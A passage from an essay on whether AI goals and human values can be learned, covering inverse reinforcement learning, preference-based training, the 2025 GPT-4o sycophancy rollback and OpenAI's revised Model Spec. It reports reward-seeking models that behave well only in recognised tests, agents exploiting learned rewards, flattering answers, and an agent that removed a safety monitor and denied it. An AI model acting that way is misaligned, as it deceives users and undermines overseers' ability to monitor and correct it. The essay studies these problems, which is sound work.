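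The criticism from the other side has also been useful. Hubinger and colleagues argued that we can't tell from behaviour alone what a system is optimizing for. Researchers could mostly set this aside while studying game agents, because they could design a level that separated the two goals. The problem became important again with reward-seekers, which can behave well in every test they recognize as a test. If researchers had decided in 2022 that goals are only patterns in observed behaviour, they would have had to reopen the question within four years.

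It is harder to credit an experiment to the view that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the observer. Still, Højmark and colleagues take a similar approach when they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. They also require the behaviour to keep following those beliefs when somebody changes them, which Dennett's observer could not normally check.

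The language models that Højmark and colleagues tested did not exist in 2019, and neither did their method of changing a model's beliefs. We therefore shouldn't conclude that researchers could have skipped the early debate, or that more of it would have produced these experiments sooner. Researchers are also still debating vocabulary. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current language is holding alignment science back, and proposes describing language models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. Betley wants people to judge the proposal by whether it helps them understand, predict and align models. This is an advantage because they can try it before agreeing that it is right.

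The original question could also become important again if somebody found an explicit objective in a language model and could redirect the model's plans by replacing it. Developers would then have a good reason to look for one in every model they train.

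## Theory and practice on whether human values can be learned

Researchers proved years ago that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value, yet developers now routinely train AI systems on human judgements. These facts are compatible because the proofs concern only whether a complete record of someone's behaviour could single out what that person wants. People who ask whether values are learnable may instead want to know whether a system could learn an approximation good enough to use, or whether a system that knows what people want will act on it.

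### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, which specifies what someone does in each situation, and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal if nothing matters. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero function, but they had to choose it without guidance from the data.

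Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Researchers can reduce the rest by watching the same person in other environments, just as a maze with blue doors would reveal the maze-solving agent's goal. But this works only if they know how well the person chooses. Real people forget things and plan badly, so researchers have to work out both what someone's goals are and how that person pursues them.

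Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much harder this makes the problem. They call whatever turns a person's reward function R into a policy π a planner, p, so that

p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning, although coffee is also available. At least three explanations fit.

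| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| She picks whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| She has no preferences and a fixed habit of drinking tea | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three explanations predict that she will have tea tomorrow, so watching her for another year would not help tell them apart. The same problem arises with a lifetime of behavior. Let R be 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Then a maximizer of R, a minimizer of −R, and someone with no preferences but habits that produce the same actions all behave identically.

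A helper who cannot rule out any reward function has no safe option. Suppose tea and coffee could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the helper always brings tea, the worst case is that tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, a loss of 2 compared with bringing coffee. Choosing by coin flip reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss.

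#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones, and the second explanation of the tea drinker does look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But a short program can also construct any of the three explanations above from the policy. They are all close to the minimum length, so a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

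A realistic explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. It would also have to assume one view of what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about within and between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but do not prove it.

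Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about this, simplicity still can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its mirror image. The mirror image reverses the sign of the true reward function and pairs it with a planner that does whatever the original planner would do for the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. They acknowledge that some programming languages make the realistic explanation very short, but we would have to know the right explanation to choose such a language.

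They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation. People evidently have some, since they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. So the result shows that a learner needs more than behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, not that values are unlearnable.

### Which data narrow the answer

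If researchers assume a model of how people choose, they can work out how much each kind of data would narrow down the possible reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does this for several kinds, assuming unlimited data. It treats ambiguity as a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data would lead to different decisions. By that standard, most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment the data came from.

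One of their results is surprising. Suppose a person compares two outcomes, A and B, and makes occasional mistakes, with fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. A common model of this is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

where r is the reward of each outcome. Under this model, a person who makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. If someone prefers A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent of the time, A must be worth 1 more than B, and B must be worth 2 more than C. A person who never erred would choose A over B and B over C every time, which would reveal only the order. The order isn't enough to decide between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. With the sizes, we can calculate that the coin flip is worth 1.5 more than C and B is worth 2 more, so B is better.

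This precision is possible only if the mistakes follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that it would be lost with many other kinds of error, and that real people are rarely perfectly rational, or irrational in exactly the way a model assumes.

A learned reward function can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a lever gives an apple or a pear with equal probability, and a person's behaviour shows that pulling it is worth 1 on average. Both fruits might be worth 1, or the apple might be worth 3 and the pear −1, or the reverse. In a new place where the lever gives an apple 90 percent of the time, pulling it would be worth 1, 2.6 or −0.6 respectively, so the person's earlier behaviour doesn't show whether a robot should pull it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward could take any value wherever the new environment works differently.

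More varied data can solve this particular problem. A researcher could ask the person to compare getting an apple with getting a pear, or watch them use several levers. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something the other doesn't. They also find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps, so varying the environment may be more useful than varying the kind of data. None of this helps a researcher decide which model of human choice to assume.

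### Training on comparisons

Developers went ahead with such a model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Their method repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
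2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains to earn as much of that reward as it can.

The network uses the formula above, with r as the total reward over a clip. Chess ratings work in much the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, which was to assume that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time, however large the difference in reward. The change matters most when preferences are clear. If people choose A over B 94 percent of the time, A's reward is 2.8 higher than B's under the original formula and 4.5 higher under the revised one, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which figure is right.

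The method worked well. People compared clips covering less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, spending a few seconds on each comparison, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it the backflip. Christiano and colleagues would ideally have chosen comparisons by their expected value of information, but they left that to later work. Instead, they trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. This made the results worse on some tasks.

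The central assumption is that human errors are random. A careless rater will sometimes pick the worse clip, but these errors average out over hundreds of comparisons. If something consistently fools the rater, the network learns to reward it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same formula and cautions that leaving out people's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

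Christiano and colleagues could check their results without settling the foundations, just as mathematicians used calculus before anyone had made it rigorous. Many of their tasks were video games and robot simulations that already had a score, so they could hide the score during training and see how well the agent did on it. They could judge the backflip by watching it. They also found that the agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, and that collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

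Developers later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions and give more helpful answers. This removed some of the checks, because a conversation has no hidden score and a person who asks for medical or legal advice often can't tell whether the answer is good.

### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the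 model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

The choice model shows why more ratings would not have exposed the problem. Suppose users rate a flattering answer above a more accurate one 73 percent of the time. The network then gives the flattering answer a reward 1 higher. Users may want flattery more than accuracy, or they may want accuracy, but flattery distorts their judgement. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but on a small scale, both explanations predict the same ratings, so a million more ratings would only measure the 73 percent more precisely.

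OpenAI treated the ratings as a mistake when it withdrew the update. It also had evidence from the many people who complained after seeing what the model had told them or others. Skalse and colleagues' result about combining data applies here, because complaints and ratings rule out different possibilities. But complaints are also behaviour, and somebody still had to decide that a considered complaint counts for more than a quick thumbs up. Most people would make the same decision, which is probably why so few noticed the assumption.

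According to OpenAI, the older reward signal, which also relied partly on human judgement, had been restraining sycophancy, so it would be unfair to blame preference comparisons alone. The case shows that the quality of the judgements matters and that a developer can make a system worse by adding a lot of poor data to a smaller amount of good data.

### Do language models already know what people value?

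Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made one part of alignment much easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. Yudkowsky had once imagined a wish-granting device that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building and throwing her clear. He used the example to argue that human wishes are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. By 2023, people could describe such a plan to GPT-4 and get an explanation of why it wasn't what the person wanted. Barnett took this as evidence that developers could get a usable specification of human values, about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, well before anyone built a superintelligence.

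Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that their worry was that it wouldn't care. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He agreed that they had expected this, but he thought they had also expected it to be hard to write a specification of human values that people could inspect and use before a superintelligence existed. Much of the argument that followed was about what MIRI's older essays had meant.

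The two sides contradict each other less than it seemed, because they address different questions. Barnett gives strong evidence that a system can learn a good approximation of human values. MIRI's reply is about whether a system will act on what it has learned, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions provide little evidence about that. The two sides still disagree about how much a good approximation helps. A developer could use one language model's judgement to train another, but the experiments on reward-seeking suggest that the second model might learn to produce whatever the first rates highly.

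Judging ordinary plans is also different from judging plans selected because the judge rates them highly. Suppose one possible plan in a thousand is terrible but gets a perfect rating. A system that considers ten random plans and takes the highest-rated one has about a 1 percent chance of encountering such a plan. If it considers 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. An approximation of human values can therefore be good enough for a chatbot's advice but not for a powerful planner to maximize.

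*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) questions whether fluent answers show understanding. It argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one can't easily agree with an adult on a fair division, even if both want to be fair. Likewise, an image classifier learned to label pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background.

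That is a good reason to test a model's concepts in unfamiliar cases, but a weaker reason to doubt Barnett. The classifier was trained only on labelled pictures, whereas a language model can discuss whether a wolf would still be a wolf without snow. Rane and colleagues also rely on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that any amount of observed speech fits many possible meanings. That argument applies equally to people, who still understand each other well enough for most purposes.

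### Are preferences the right target?

Other critics object that preferences are not the same as values. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticized what they call the "preferentist" approach to alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this approach as assuming that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards suited to a system's role, such as those for a good assistant, and align the system with those standards. The sycophantic update illustrates their point, since a good assistant sometimes tells people things they would rather not hear.

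Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample exaggerates this to some extent. They started with four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and chose from later papers that cited them. All four are closely tied to training on human feedback, so papers that cite them are more likely than others to be about preferences. The finding is still informative about the most influential line of work, which is the one developers built their products on.

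Smart and colleagues also report a much stronger claim by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, that reliable alignment of language models is provably impossible. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many "misaligned" functions, so Arvan concludes that a model is far more likely to have learned one of those than the intended one. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Infinitely many functions also fit every past reading of a thermometer but give wrong readings tomorrow, and thermometers are still reliable. How likely a system is to have a particular function depends on how it was built or trained, so we can't work out that likelihood by counting functions.

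Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "alignment" for at least three aims, and that progress on one can set back another. Their example is a method for making language models state fewer falsehoods.

| Aim | What researchers want to align | Would fewer falsehoods help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | A system's performance on the tasks people give it | Yes |
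| Social judiciousness | The effects of a system in the society that uses it | Often, since it would spread less misinformation |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable system is trying to bring about | Perhaps not, if it mainly makes the system more capable |

This explains some of the confusion about whether training on preferences "worked". The training clearly made systems better at doing what users ask. Its social effects are mixed, as the sycophantic update shows, and it provides little evidence about what a much more capable system would pursue. The conflict in their example isn't inevitable, though. Jha and colleagues note that people worried about takeover might accept more accurate models if developers also took specific countermeasures, so the aims conflict under some interventions but can be combined under others.

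### Writing the values down

Developers also tell models in words what they should value. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised document also explains which instructions take priority when they conflict, and how a model should use earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants.

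Such a list would have been useless to the agents of 2017 because they could not read. It is useful now because language models have learned from human writing what people usually mean by words such as "harm" and "care". Barnett was right about this. These words also supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which the Spec takes a position on human error. The Spec warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as if the user had already decided against sending the email. The model can therefore consider that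 people's choices may be mistakes, but it has to leave the final judgement to them. That is a sensible response to the ambiguity, because the user's decision will show when the model is wrong about what they really want.

Words also leave plenty of ambiguity. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A model that has seen only easy examples can weigh honesty against care in several different ways and still fit all of them, just as two different goals fit every red door in the agent's maze. Harder examples would distinguish between more of these ways of weighing the values.

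A clear description also does not ensure that a model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. The agent had very likely learned that people object to this.

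### Was it right to build first?

A Bayesian would say that Christiano and colleagues were right not to wait. More behavioural data could not have resolved the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and any method of learning from people would have needed some assumption about how people choose. For a simulated robot, a wrong assumption would have led to a bad backflip, which would have been easy to see and harmed no one. So even if the team could have learned the answer to the theoretical question without any effort, it would hardly have changed what they did next.

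The calculation is different for releasing a product. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update is worth 10 if users' ratings reflect what they want and −200 if the ratings mostly reward flattery, and that the chance of the second case is 4 percent. The expected value of releasing the update is 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6. A perfect test for sycophancy would let the developer release only good updates, raising the expected value to 9.6, so the test is worth 8. A test can therefore be well worth running even when releasing without one has a positive expected value. If the developer can limit the loss to 20 by withdrawing a bad update quickly, the test is worth only 0.8. OpenAI did withdraw its update quickly, though it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had.

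OpenAI also had reason to think of such a test. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had reported that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. A team that had written down "human errors are random" as a working assumption would have seen that result as evidence against it.

Critical rationalists would judge the theory and the practice differently. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares Armstrong and Mindermann's result with two physical theories that make all the same predictions. No data could refute only one of them, and a physicist can use either. But a helper can't use just any explanation of the tea drinker's behaviour, because the explanations call for different drinks. Popper's method therefore can't determine what somebody wants from their behaviour alone, and he would not have considered the dispute over the three explanations scientific.

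But the assumption that human errors are random is a bold scientific claim in Popper's sense. Researchers can test it by showing raters which of two answers is correct and asking them to choose again. If raters consistently switch from the flattering answer to the correct one, their first choices contained a systematic error. This test relies on the assumption that informed choices are better evidence of what people want than uninformed ones. Nobody can derive that from behaviour either, but people who disagree about almost everything else in alignment would probably accept it.

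The theory predicted some of what went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that a learner that assumes people's errors are random will misread consistent ones, and sycophancy is a clear case. They could not have predicted that the problem would be flattery, or how serious it would be. The most extreme possibilities they raised have caused no trouble in practice. Developers don't build systems that infer people want the opposite of everything they choose, because the choice model rules that out from the start. Someone who read the theorem as a forecast in 2017 would have expected learning from people to fail far more badly than it did.

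Their theorem concerns what a system can learn about people, not how it will use that knowledge, so it doesn't apply to the agent that removed its monitor. Hubinger and colleagues' worry that training can produce unintended objectives is closer to that case, though we can't tell from a single incident what the agent was pursuing.

Building first was therefore easier to justify in 2017 than in 2025, although the theoretical question had not changed. The assumption about human error was first made for convenience, when raters were judging two-second clips. Developers then carried it over to conversations, where people often can't tell a good answer from a pleasant one. Christiano and colleagues could have set a reopening condition to catch this, such as re-examining the assumption as soon as anyone used it for work that raters could not check themselves.
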